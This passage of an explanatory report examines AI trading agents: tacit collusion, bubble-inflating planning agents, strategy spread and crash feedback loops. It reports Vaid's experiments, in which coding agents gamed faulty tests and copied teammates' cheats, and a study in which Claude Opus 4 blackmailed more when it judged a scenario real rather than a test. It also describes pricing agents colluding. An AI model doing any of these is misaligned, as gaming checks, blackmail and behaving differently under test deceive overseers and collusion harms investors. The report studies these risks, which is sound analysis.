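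However, the noisy result depends on the menu of orders the agents could choose from. Agents that learned nothing useful and settled on arbitrary orders from that menu would also earn more than the competitive profit, so the score alone can't show how much of the effect comes from over-pruning. The increase in collusion as random trading grew is better evidence for over-pruning.

### Who pays for the collusion

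In the quiet market, each agent made about 54 a round in the model's units of money, and the investors who ignored news lost about 108. These investors would have lost most of that even without collusion, because the agents knew what the asset was worth and the investors didn't. If the agents' profits were about 10% above the competitive level, collusion accounts for only about 10 of the 108.

In the noisy market the agents again made about 54 each, this time from losses of 88 among the investors who ignored news and 20 among the noise traders. When the researchers made the random orders two and a half times larger still, the noise traders lost about 125 and the investors who ignored news gained about 16. The market maker broke even throughout. Which customers lose money can therefore change with market conditions, even when the agents' profits hardly change.

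Collusion also made the market work less well for people who never traded with the agents. In both quiet and noisy markets, more collusion came with lower liquidity, larger pricing errors and less informative prices. Dou and colleagues measure how informative prices are by comparing the variance of informed traders' orders with the variance of random orders. In the two-trader example, a perfect cartel buys 1,200 shares where competitors would buy 1,600. Variance scales with the square of order size, so prices would become about 44% less informative. These wider effects may do more damage than the transfer of money caused by collusion.

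A regulator's measures against one kind of collusion can encourage the other. For example, an exchange might make it harder for trading programs to punish rivals by limiting how much of the past they can take into account, but Dou and colleagues warn that simpler programs may be more prone to over-pruning. Current competition law is also of little help, since it generally requires communication or a shared intention, and these agents act without either.

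### Agents that plan a price path together

The collusion described so far makes prices too slow to reflect news. Agents that plan ahead may instead push prices too far. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2026) gives the learning agents an explicit planning module, which lets them anticipate how today's trades will affect tomorrow's opportunities. The market now includes trend followers, whom the paper calls positive-feedback investors, and arbitrageurs who bet against mispriced assets with limited money.

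An invented example shows how the agents could profit. Good news raises a share's value from $10.00 to $11.00. As before, each share bought adds a tenth of a cent to the price. Two agents buy 750 shares each, which takes the price to $11.50, 50 cents more than the share is worth. The feedback investors buy 1,000 shares for every dollar that the price rose in the previous round, so they buy 1,500. The agents sell 500 of their 1,500 shares into this demand, and the price climbs to $12.50. In the next round, the feedback investors buy another 1,000 shares, and the agents sell their last 1,000 at $12.50.

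The price has stopped rising, so the feedback investors stop buying, and it falls back to $11.00. Each agent has made $750. Without the feedback investors, each agent would have made about $111 by competing on the news. The feedback investors have lost $3,750, more than twice what the agents made, because everyone else who sold at the inflated prices also profited at their expense.

The example assumes that both agents stick to the plan, but Dou identifies two reasons why they might not. Once the price is far above the share's value, each agent has an incentive to sell before the other does. And if one agent abandons the plan early, before there is much of a bubble, the other has little means of punishing it. The quiet-market strategy of reacting to the last price isn't enough to solve these problems. The planning agents in the simulations settled, without communicating, on what Dou calls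 compounded price-trigger rules, which combine several such reactions.

Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets* describes the resulting pattern. When the asset's underlying value rises, the agents buy together and amplify the increase, then wind down their positions as the price returns to the true value. They also do the reverse, driving the price too low and profiting from the recovery. The planning agents converged on this strategy when feedback trading was strong. Agents with ordinary, "reactive" Q-learning did not do so in the same market.

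The paper concludes that this behaviour makes markets significantly more fragile. Goldstein also reports greater volatility but doesn't quantify it, so it is hard to say whether the effect would be distinguishable from a market's ordinary fluctuations. Its size presumably depends heavily on the number of feedback investors and how much money the arbitrageurs have, both of which the modeller chooses.

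The result does establish that better planning doesn't make learning agents better for the market. These agents found a more profitable and more disruptive way to coordinate, although one might have hoped that more capable agents would get rid of the over-pruning mistake and compete properly.

### Language models that set prices

An agent built on a language model can draw on what it learned about business from its training text, so it doesn't have to discover collusion by trial and error. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had such agents set prices in a market similar to the one Calvano and colleagues used. Within a few hundred rounds, the agents reached prices above the competitive level, though nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions considerably changed the prices they charged. Their written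 plans suggested that they were keeping prices up partly to avoid a price war.

This makes one common defence of pricing software look weaker, namely that a Q-learning agent needs an enormous number of rounds to learn to collude, which few real markets could provide. A language model doesn't need those rounds. But it is also easier to influence, since a few words can probably lower prices as well as raise them, and a regulator can read a company's instructions to its agent much more easily than a Q-learning agent's table of several thousand value estimates. Language-model agents running simulated vending businesses have also formed price cartels.

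### Would it happen outside a simulation?

The agents in Dou and colleagues' market took between about 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle on their strategies. The researchers applied a strict test, waiting until no agent had changed its strategy for a million rounds. At one round per second, an exchange open for six and a half hours a day would need more than three years to complete 20 million rounds and about 8,500 years to complete 50 billion. No firm would run a strategy for that long while it learned, and the market would have changed many times by then.

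Dou and colleagues answer that firms train their programs in simulated markets before using real money, so the learning need not take place on an exchange. That is a fair reply, but agents learn to collude with particular rivals, and a firm doesn't have its competitors' programs to train against. It would probably use copies of its own. Two agents that had each learned to cooperate with copies of themselves might not cooperate with each other. For example, they might react to different price movements and treat each other's normal trading as cheating.

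This is why it matters that the agents in the main experiments all used the same algorithm with the same settings. In a March 2025 version of the paper, Dou and colleagues wrote that similarity helps both kinds of collusion but isn't necessary. The later version includes experiments with agents that learn at different speeds, though the agents of two competing firms would probably differ more than that. In *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, an interview published by Wharton, the researchers list similar algorithms, concentrated AI technology and a monopoly on data among the factors that increase the capacity for collusion. If many firms built their agents on the same few models, the assumption that agents are alike would become more realistic.

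A firm could also try to outperform its rivals with a better algorithm. It could easily justify this in the noisy market, where an agent that had not given up on large orders could trade 900 shares against its rival's 600 and earn $810 instead of $720. Dou and colleagues argued in the March version that firms would hold off because competitors would upgrade too, shrinking everyone's profits. This argument is not very persuasive because it requires firms to show the same restraint towards each other that their agents supposedly learn without any foresight. Trading firms spend heavily on better technology even when they expect competitors to catch up, and a single firm upgrading would be enough to end the restraint.

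Another objection is that apparent collusion may just be a failure to experiment enough. Several studies, including Abada and Lambin's *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023), have found high profits among learning agents without any punishment. Dou and colleagues reply that most of this work relies on simplified algorithms. They estimate that their own agents would try each order size about 1.3 million times through random experiments alone. That averages only about 430 tries in each of the 3,100 situations an agent can tell apart, but in the quiet market the agents clearly do react to a rival's trades.

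The critics are largely right about the noisy market, and Dou and colleagues hardly dispute this, since over-pruning is by definition a mistake in learning. In the earlier version, over-pruning got worse when agents gave more weight to recent results. A developer could reduce it by lowering the learning rate, but training would take even longer. The distinction also may not matter to the agents' customers, who get the same bad prices whether the cause is a clever strategy or a mistake in learning.

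Experiments on people always raise the question of external validity, meaning whether people behave the same way in the laboratory and outside it. Goldstein argues that this concern is unlikely to arise with AI agents, because they "do not know the difference between the two". This is literally true of a Q-learning agent, which observes two asset values and a price and cannot tell from them whether the money is real.

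Language models can often recognise a test, and some then behave differently. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) put models in charge of a fictional company's email and gave them a reason to blackmail an executive. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that it thought the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it thought it was being tested. These remarks may not reflect what drove the model's behaviour, but a gap that large is a good reason not to assume that a language model which prices fairly in a simulated market will do so in a real one. A model might also recognise a textbook pricing game and play it the way textbooks recommend.

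Even for the simplest agents, Goldstein's argument doesn't cover the people around them. The agent in a simulation may be identical to the one a firm would use, but the investors in these models, like the traders in Byrd's exchange, follow a formula however much they lose. Real investors can take their money elsewhere, and real competitors can enter the market when they notice unusually high profits. Either would weaken collusion, as would a wider choice of orders or a market maker who grew suspicious.

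Data from real exchanges could settle some of this, but Goldstein points out that researchers have no records of which traders use which algorithms. The petrol-station study dealt with a similar lack of records by looking for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. This method is harder to use on an exchange, where orders are usually anonymous and a single firm may run many programs at once.

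## How a profitable strategy spreads through many agents

A profitable strategy can spread among agents in three ways. Investors move money to whatever has recently been profitable, so programs that use the strategy grow and new ones appear. Agents that can see each other's work can copy it. Agents built on the same model can also arrive at the same strategy independently. How a strategy spreads affects what would stop it. Falling profits drive away investors, but they may not deter an agent that is imitating a teammate or following an instruction.

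### Entry until the profit runs out

Take the underpriced share from the previous section. It trades at $10.00 and is worth $12.40, so the gap v is $2.40, and each share bought raises the price by λ, a tenth of a cent. This time any number of traders can join in. If n traders compete and buy X shares in total, a trader who buys x of them makes x(v − λX). Setting the derivative to zero gives v − λX − λx = 0. All n traders buy the same amount, so X = nx, and each buys v/[(n + 1)λ] shares for a profit of

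v²/[(n + 1)²λ]

Suppose each trader also spends $40 a round on data and computing.

| Traders | Shares each | Final price | Profit each, before costs | Profit each, after costs | Sellers' total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | $11.20 | $1,440 | $1,400 | $1,440 |
| 2 | 800 | $11.60 | $640 | $600 | $1,280 |
| 5 | 400 | $12.00 | $160 | $120 | $800 |
| 11 | 200 | $12.20 | $40 | $0 | $440 |
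| 12 | 185 | $12.22 | $34 | −$6 | $409 |

Entry stops at 11 traders, where each trader's profit just covers the cost. In general, with a cost of c per round, entry stops at n = v/√(λc) − 1. If cheaper software cut the cost from $40 to $10, entry would stop at 23 traders.

With competition, the people who sell to the traders lose $440 in total instead of $1,440, and the price ends up 20 cents from the share's real value instead of $1.20. This is the usual argument that competition solves the problem, but the later entrants contribute little. When the eleventh trader joins, the other ten lose about $76 between them and the sellers lose $36 less. E is therefore −$40, while P is zero after costs. The eleventh trader spends $40 on data and computing, which moves the final price 1.8 cents closer to the share's real value.

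### The minority game

In the share example, every trader knows how many others there are. Physicists have used a game to study what happens when agents have to guess. Moro's *The Minority Game* traces it to a puzzle by the economist Brian Arthur, in which people decide each week whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't too full, knowing only how many went in past weeks. If everyone expects a crowd, nobody goes. In Challet and Zhang's precise version, an odd number N of agents each pick one of two sides, such as buying or selling, and the agents on the less crowded side win.

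The agents remember which side won in each of the last m rounds. A strategy is a table that assigns "buy" or "sell" to each of the 2^m possible histories. With m = 2 there are four histories, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible strategies. Each agent receives a few strategies at random, usually two. It scores each one by how well it would have done and plays the one with the best score so far.

Volatility here is σ², the variance of the number of buyers minus the number of sellers. If each of the N agents chose by coin toss, σ²/N would be 1, so with 301 agents the numbers of buyers and sellers would typically differ by about 17. In simulations where every agent has two strategies, σ²/N depends only on the ratio α = 2^m/N.

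With 301 agents and m = 2, α is about 0.013. The agents hold 602 strategies between them, but only 16 different strategies exist, so each has about 38 holders. When a strategy pulls ahead, many of its holders switch to it at once, which puts them in the majority and makes them lose, and then they abandon it together. In this crowded phase the swings grow in proportion to N, so ten times as many agents produce swings ten times as large. If the agents chose by tossing coins, the swings would be only about three times as large.

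With m = 7, α is about 0.43, and the agents' strategies now differ enough that they split more evenly than they would by tossing coins, even though each is only trying to win. *Econophysics* (2009), a review of such models, reports that fluctuations are smallest at α ≈ 0.34. With m = 15, there are so many possible histories that the agents learn little from them and do about as well as they would by tossing coins.

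Adding agents without adding variety therefore leads back to the crowded phase. With m = 7, increasing the number of agents from 301 to 3,010 lowers α from 0.43 to 0.04. A broker can sign up new customers much faster than AI companies can produce models that behave differently, so markets with AI agents may be heading toward the crowded phase.

The crowded phase gives reason to doubt that competition solves the problem. *Strategy Selection in the Minority Game* calls this phase efficient because the agents immediately use up any exploitable information in the past results. Yet they win less often than they would by guessing, and their attempts to profit still make the market swing back and forth. In the other phase, some predictable opportunities remain and the agents do better than they would by guessing.

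The game is only a loose model of a market, as Moro acknowledges. It has no price, and every winner earns the same. Real traders can also profit by being in the majority, for example if they buy early in a bubble.

### Money that follows past returns

*How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* has both prices and investors who reward success. The wealth W of each of its three groups (value investors, who look for cheap shares, trend followers and noise traders) changes with the group's return π:

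W(t + 1) = [1 + fπ(t)]W(t)

When f = 1, each group keeps its gains and losses. When f is above 1, outside investors also add money to groups that have done well and withdraw it from groups that have done badly.

Each group's return falls as its share of total wealth grows, but by very different amounts. Near the point where all three groups earn the same return, about 2.05% a year, a one-percentage-point rise in the trend followers' share lowers their annual return by about 0.19 points. The same rise in their own share lowers value investors' return by about 0.11 points and noise traders' by less than 0.01.

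The mutualism near the balance point doesn't hold everywhere, because a group's effect on the others can change sign as wealth shifts between groups. When value investors hold 55% of the wealth, more money in trend following lowers value investors' returns, while more money in value investing still helps trend followers. This makes trend followers predators in the biological sense, even though their trading rule hasn't changed. A regulator would need to know how much money each group had to classify the rule as exploitative or harmless.

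On average, money flows towards the balance point, as the entry arithmetic suggests. Individual runs of the simulation look very different. After 200 simulated years, the groups' shares of wealth were often still more than 20% away from it, mainly because investors can't tell a good strategy from a lucky one. The time needed to tell them apart is roughly

τ = (s/ΔS)²

where ΔS is the difference in the strategies' Sharpe ratios (average return divided by its standard deviation) and s is the number of standard deviations of confidence required. If one strategy's annual Sharpe ratio is 0.1 higher than another's, two standard deviations of confidence take (2/0.1)² = 400 years.

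The twelfth trader in the share example has the same difficulty. That trader loses about $6 a round, but if luck makes profits vary by $500 from one round to the next, it takes around 28,000 rounds to be reasonably sure of the loss. Impatient investors don't bring the market to its long-run state any faster either. When the researchers varied f between 0.1 and 3, the market approached that state at about the same rate, presumably because investors who move their money faster are mostly reacting to luck.

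In the meantime, prices are more volatile and less accurate. In one 200-year run, the three groups' wealth explained 79% of the variation in the stock's volatility and 33% of the variation in mispricing. Both increased with trend followers' wealth and decreased as value investors grew richer. The worst bursts of volatility came when value investors suddenly lost money while trend followers still had plenty.

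A regulator that drove out trend followers might impoverish value investors, who keep prices in line, because the two groups' wealth tended to rise and fall together. The result also depends on the choice to give value investors a leverage limit of 8, compared with 1 for the other groups. Borrowing on that scale makes sudden losses more likely. Real funds with borrowed money and similar holdings did suffer sudden losses in August 2007, but the model has only three fixed strategies, and the researchers did not fit it to records of who traded with whom.

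### Copying a teammate's cheat

An agent that sees another agent succeed with a strategy can adopt it without needing years of returns. The most detailed evidence comes from programming. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with some 20,000 agents on reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent had to solve a problem that came with several tests, one of which was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

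Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions, which marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted.

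Agents often copied a cheat even after it had been rejected. Copying fell only from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer accepted only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat shows other agents both that cheating is allowed and how to do it, and that a rejection removes the permission but leaves the working code available to copy.

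Vaid tested how far cheating spreads from one agent in 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. The share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Part of this gap may be due to the problems themselves, since a problem that leads one agent to cheat probably leads its neighbours to cheat too. When the honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, cheating reached only 12%.

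The cheating did not always last. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. But in a separate experiment, agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. Models also differed greatly. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

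A trading firm whose agents share a log of past trades has a record much like Vaid's. The automatic check is the profit and loss statement, and any strategy with a positive P passes it, including spoofing. An agent that reads the log would find a method that appears to be approved. If the compliance department later condemned the trade but left it in the log, Vaid's results suggest that some agents would still imitate it. A warning would be most useful before the profit appears, because 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the cheat had already been accepted, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label.

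Other features of the experiments don't carry over to markets. An honest trading strategy can make money, whereas honest code could never pass the faulty test, so the temptation to cheat may be weaker in a market. Rival firms keep their code private and go to court to protect their strategies, so copying would mostly happen within one firm or among customers who share instructions online. Many trading strategies also earn less as more agents use them, while a trick for passing a faulty test works equally well however many agents use it, so a market may slow copying in a way that Vaid's tests could not.

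### Many traders, one model

Agents that never see each other's work can still act alike if they reason alike. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models traded in a market designed to produce bubbles when people trade in it. The models mostly kept the price near the asset's real value, and their strategies varied less than people's. Such similarity is useful when the models are right, but their mistakes don't cancel out.

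Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, put this into a formula. They split each agent's order into a part that pushes the price towards the asset's real value and a remainder. If the remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between agents, the variance of their average over N agents is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks the first term but leaves the second, ρσ², unchanged. Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and found a σ² of 0.021 and a ρσ² of 0.010. If ten agents were independent, the variance of their average would be 0.0021. With this much correlation it is about 0.011, and adding a million more agents would lower it only to about 0.010.

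Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. Seven models yield only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so one unusual model could have strongly affected the result.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. The errors of agents running the same model had a correlation of 0.68. Since N agents with error correlation ρ are equivalent to N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent forecasters, ten such agents are equivalent to about 1.4. Agents running different models had a correlation of 0.40, so ten of them are equivalent to about 2.2. Using several models helps, but much less than the number of models suggests.

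Whether the similarity harms a market depends on the information the agents receive. In simulations by Ross and colleagues, prices followed the asset's real value more closely as language models replaced random traders. The researchers then showed every agent eight comments per round claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. When only language models traded, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline. The test was harsh because the comments included explicit instructions to trade on a lower estimate, and no trader had a different source of information.

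News can also concentrate a mixed market's orders in one model family. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, set up markets with five agents from each of the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, all small, older models. They changed only the wording of a company announcement. When a layoff notice included an explanation, Mistral's share of the orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%, and the agents as a group switched from selling to buying. Mistral agents were a third of the traders throughout, so a supervisor who only counted the models in use would have missed the shift.

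### The same decision without contact

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, compared Q-learning with a language model in a setting where acting alike can be costly. Fifty investors each have a share in a fund, and 30 of them decide whether to redeem it now for $1.00 or stay. The fund has to sell $1.25 of assets for every dollar it pays out. If W investors redeem, each of those who stay later receives

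2θ(50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

where θ measures how well the fund's investments do. With θ = 0.6, an investor who stays gets $1.20 if nobody redeems, $1.00 if 20 others do, and only $0.79 if all 29 others do. It is best to stay if the others stay and to redeem if they redeem.

The 30 Q-learning agents each had their own table of estimates, but they all learned to redeem when θ is below about 0.56 and otherwise stay. This rule is the best response to investors who decide by tossing a coin, which is roughly how the other agents behaved early in training.

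Anand and colleagues then added a risk of default. The fund now returned 2 with probability θ and zero otherwise, so the average payoffs were unchanged. The Q-learning agents began to redeem far more often, even at values of θ where staying was better whatever the others did. They had learned from defaults to avoid staying, which is the same kind of mistake as the over-pruning in Dou and colleagues' noisy markets. Over-pruning made the agents in those markets richer, but here all the agents learned the mistake separately and it left them, and everyone else in the fund, worse off.

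The language model, DeepSeek's R1, ignored the default risk, as an agent should if it is maximizing its average payoff. But when 30 copies received the same prompt, they disagreed for intermediate values of θ. Some expected the others to choose the outcome that was best for everyone and stayed, while others prepared for the worst and redeemed. When each copy received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ, they all reasoned the same way. In one such round, with θ at 0.55, all 30 calculated a cut-off and compared their estimates with it. Sixteen redeemed and 14 stayed because their estimates differed.

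So agents that run on the same model won't necessarily make the same decision. The experiment used a single language model in a game played once, and Anand and colleagues found that even removing the story about a fund from the prompt reduced redemptions. This makes it hard to predict from such results whether agents acting for thousands of brokerage customers would sell together.

Other work suggests that the rules around a model matter as much as the model. In the simulated wealth-management market of *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026), making the automated selling rules less synchronised reduced market-wide selling, but spreading customers across more AI providers did not. The number of users may also matter. *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026) describes a model by Meng and Chen in which systemic risk grows faster than the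 share of traders who use AI, which is close to the definition of a destabilising strategy.

In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) launched *Project Logos* with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will put language-model portfolio managers in a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. It aims to find out which conditions make the managers' decisions more or less correlated. BIS lists the project as ongoing and plans to publish a report, but it has not announced any results.

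### When competition wears a strategy out

In the underpriced-share example, competition shrinks both the traders' profits and the sellers' losses, because every purchase reduces the mispricing that makes the strategy profitable. New users can also weaken a cartel, as they did in Dou and colleagues' quiet market.

Spoofing probably becomes less profitable in a different way. As more traders post false orders, market makers have more reason to ignore the order book, and a false order then earns less. But honest orders have also become less informative, so the harm, a wider gap between buying and selling prices, remains even if spoofers no longer profit.

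Some strategies become more attractive as they spread. In Anand and colleagues' fund with θ = 0.6, an investor who redeems alone ends up 20 cents worse off than by staying, while one who redeems along with 29 others ends up 21 cents better off. Each redemption costs the investors who stay a total of 30 cents, so 30 redemptions reduce the payoff of each of the remaining 20 from $1.20 to $0.75. New users never arrive too late to benefit, so there is no equivalent of the 11-trader limit. Trend following can also become more attractive as it spreads, at least for a while, because each new buyer adds to the price rise that attracts the next.

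Competition also works only if agents abandon a strategy when it stops being profitable. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) gave agents running GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, roles such as market maker, speculator or optimist. The agents kept to their instructions even when they were losing money. When a share worth $28 started at $14, its price rose towards its real value, but when it started at $56, it stayed far too expensive for all 15 rounds. This difference may be partly because two of the eight traders were told to be optimistic and nobody could sell borrowed shares. Lopez-Lira warns that agents built on similar models could destabilise markets by reacting alike, but did not measure this.

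An agent like these would keep using a crowded strategy until its owner changed the instructions, and with results this noisy, the owner might take years to notice a problem. Agents may also be slow to look for alternatives. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites experiments by Ballestero, Hosseini, Khanna and Shorrer in which people learned to make different choices from one another when that led to better results, while language models kept choosing alike.

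The same paper simulates a freight market where language models act for shippers, with more encouraging results. On the first day, the models agreed almost completely. Whether they kept agreeing depended on the market's institutions, including how prices, capacity and ratings responded to their choices.

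## How automated selling turns into a crash

Programs that sell when prices fall can trigger one another's sales. Some sell to limit their owner's losses, and others sell because they trade with borrowed money that the owner has to repay. Whether these sales end in a small dip or a crash depends on how much selling a fall triggers and how far that selling moves the price.

### The feedback loop

Suppose bad news lowers a share's price by s%, and every fall of 1% triggers sales that push the price down by another g%. The first fall leads to a second of s × g, a third of s × g², and so on. If g is below 1, the falls get smaller and add up to

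s + sg + sg² + … = s/(1 − g)

When the initial fall is 1% and each later fall is half the one before (g = 0.5), the next falls are 0.5%, 0.25% and 0.125%, and the total approaches 2%. When g is 0.9, the same initial fall leads to a total that approaches 10%. If g is 1 or more, each fall is at least as large as the one before and the sum has no limit, so the loop doesn't stop by itself. Real selling still ends at some point, because the programs run out of shares, bargain hunters arrive or the exchange halts trading.

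The table shows what happens if each program that sells on falling prices adds 0.1 to g.

| Programs | g | Total fall | Extra fall per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% | – |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.11% | 0.11 points |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2% | 0.2 points |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10% | 1 point |
| 10 | 1 | no natural stop | – |

A single program does little damage. When nine run together, each adds about nine times as much to the price fall as it would alone, so the strategy is destabilising.

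The value of g depends on how many dollars of shares people sell in response to a 1% fall and how far each dollar of selling moves the price. Suppose a 1% fall triggers $45 million of sales, and it takes $90 million of sales to move the price by 1%. Then g is 45/90, or 0.5. If market makers withdraw many of their buy orders, so that $50 million of sales moves the price by 1%, g rises to 0.9. The total fall grows from 2% to 10%, even though no program has changed its selling rule. Market makers have good reason to withdraw, because anyone who keeps buying in a falling market collects shares that are losing value.

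Borrowing increases how much a fund has to sell when prices fall. A fund with $100 of its own and $400 of borrowed money holds $500 of shares, five times its own money. If the price falls by 1%, the shares are worth $495 and the fund's own money shrinks to $95. To get back to a ratio of five, it can hold only $475 of shares, so it has to sell $20 worth, or 4% of its holding. A fund with a ratio of ten would have to sell 9%, and a fund without debt wouldn't have to sell anything.

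Selling is more concentrated when investors choose the same loss limit. If their limits are spread evenly between 1% and 20% below today's price, each fall of 1% triggers about a twentieth of them. If everyone has chosen 5%, the first four falls trigger none and the fifth triggers all of them. An estimate of g from calm days would then be close to zero, because small falls trigger no limits.

### August 2007: similar funds and one large sale

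Competition can make a market more fragile by reducing the profits from a strategy, because funds then borrow more to keep their returns up. This apparently happened to quantitative share funds before August 2007. Many of these funds bought shares that their models rated highly and sold short an equal value of shares with poor ratings, meaning that they sold borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. Gains and losses from movements of the whole market roughly cancel out in such a portfolio, so a general fall in share prices should have done little harm.

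Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same kind. Each day, the strategy buys the previous day's worst-performing US shares and sells short the best performers. Before trading costs, its average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007. In 1998, a fund using the strategy needed positions worth twice its own money, counting both the shares it owned and those it had sold short. To match its 1998 return in 2007, it would have needed positions worth nine times its own money.

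In July 2007, many hedge funds lost heavily on American mortgages. Khandani and Lo infer that a fund or a bank's trading desk that held both mortgage investments and shares then needed cash or wanted to reduce its risk. The shares were easier to sell, so it sold those it owned and bought back those it had sold short. Other funds had similar portfolios, because they had looked for patterns in the same historical data and many used the same commercial risk software. The trades therefore lowered the prices of shares these funds owned and raised the prices of those they had sold short.

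On Tuesday 7 August, the simulated strategy lost 1.16%, even though the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose, and on Wednesday it lost another 2.83%. By then, many funds had probably reached their own loss limits or their lenders'. They cut their positions by making the same trades as the first seller, and on Thursday the strategy lost 2.86%. A fund with positions eight times its own money, a level Khandani and Lo consider realistic, would have lost just over a quarter of its money in three days.

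On Friday the strategy gained 5.92%, or 23.67% with the borrowed money. A fund that had kept all its positions would have ended the week down only 1.72%. Funds that had cut their positions on Wednesday or Thursday missed part of the recovery. The rebound is the best evidence for a forced sale, because bad news about the companies would have affected their prices for longer.

These figures allow a rough guess at g. The three losses add up to 6.85%. If Tuesday's loss was the whole initial shock and the later losses were feedback, g was 1 − 1.16/6.85, or 0.83. If the first seller also caused Wednesday's loss, g was only about 0.42. g probably also changed during the week. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2011), a follow-up using transaction data, points to a brief burst of selling on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August, followed by a temporary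 withdrawal of market-making money from 8 August.

The simulated strategy was common and, on most days, probably useful, because a fund that buys what others are selling and sells what others are buying steadies prices, much as a market maker does. The same strategy showed no visible stress in August 1998, while the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was collapsing. Khandani and Lo suggest that funds had less money in the strategy then and borrowed less. The harm in 2007 seems to have come from the number of funds using it and the size of their debts. The data don't identify the traders, so it is unknown whether some of them recognised the forced sales and deliberately made them worse.

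### 6 May 2010: a large order with a bad rule

The flash crash of 2010 followed a similar course in about half an hour. Staff of the two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published their joint findings that September. The findings are included in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the main passages and analyses the trading records.

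At 2:32 p.m. New York time, on a day when prices were already volatile and liquidity was thinning, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini futures. An E-mini is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500, and each was worth around $50,000. The company was hedging the shares it owned against a fall in prices. It used a program to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

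This rule is sensible if heavy trading means that there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon it did not. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds or less, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. If ten of them resell the same contract in turn, trading volume rises by ten without a lasting buyer. At 9% of volume, the program sold about one contract for every 11 traded. Once a contract it had sold was traded another 11 times, the program would therefore sell one more, so trading volume as well as falling prices could lead to further selling.

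Other traders bought futures while selling shares, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. At 2:45:28, the order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the volume at the start of the day. The exchange's systems then automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover.

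Many individual shares went on falling. Small investors had left stop-loss orders, instructions to sell once the price drops to a chosen level, and these orders now arrived in a market with few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and exchange-traded funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, but the cancellations didn't cover smaller losses, so a sale at half the earlier price stood. By 3:08 the E-mini was back near its level before the crash.

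### The dispute over the cause

The joint report puts the mutual fund company's order at the centre of the crash. Many people suspected the high-frequency traders instead, and Kirilenko and colleagues tested this using every completed E-mini trade from the day of the crash and the three days before. They identified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders and a much larger group as slower market makers. The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never held more than 1,500, so neither group could have absorbed an order for 75,000.

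The researchers then measured, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price. While prices were falling, the fast traders' pattern was not clearly different from the previous three days. The slower market makers' pattern did change, which fits the idea that they had reached their risk limits. Shortly before the pause, the fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, while the price fell sharply.

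Fast traders did not suddenly change their behaviour, but their usual strategy may still have made the crash worse. In the three days before the crash, they made 34% of all sales to buyers with standing orders, but 55% of the last such sales before the price dropped a step. On an ordinary day, new buy orders quickly replace the ones these sales use up. When few replacements arrive, selling just ahead of a fall probably deepens it.

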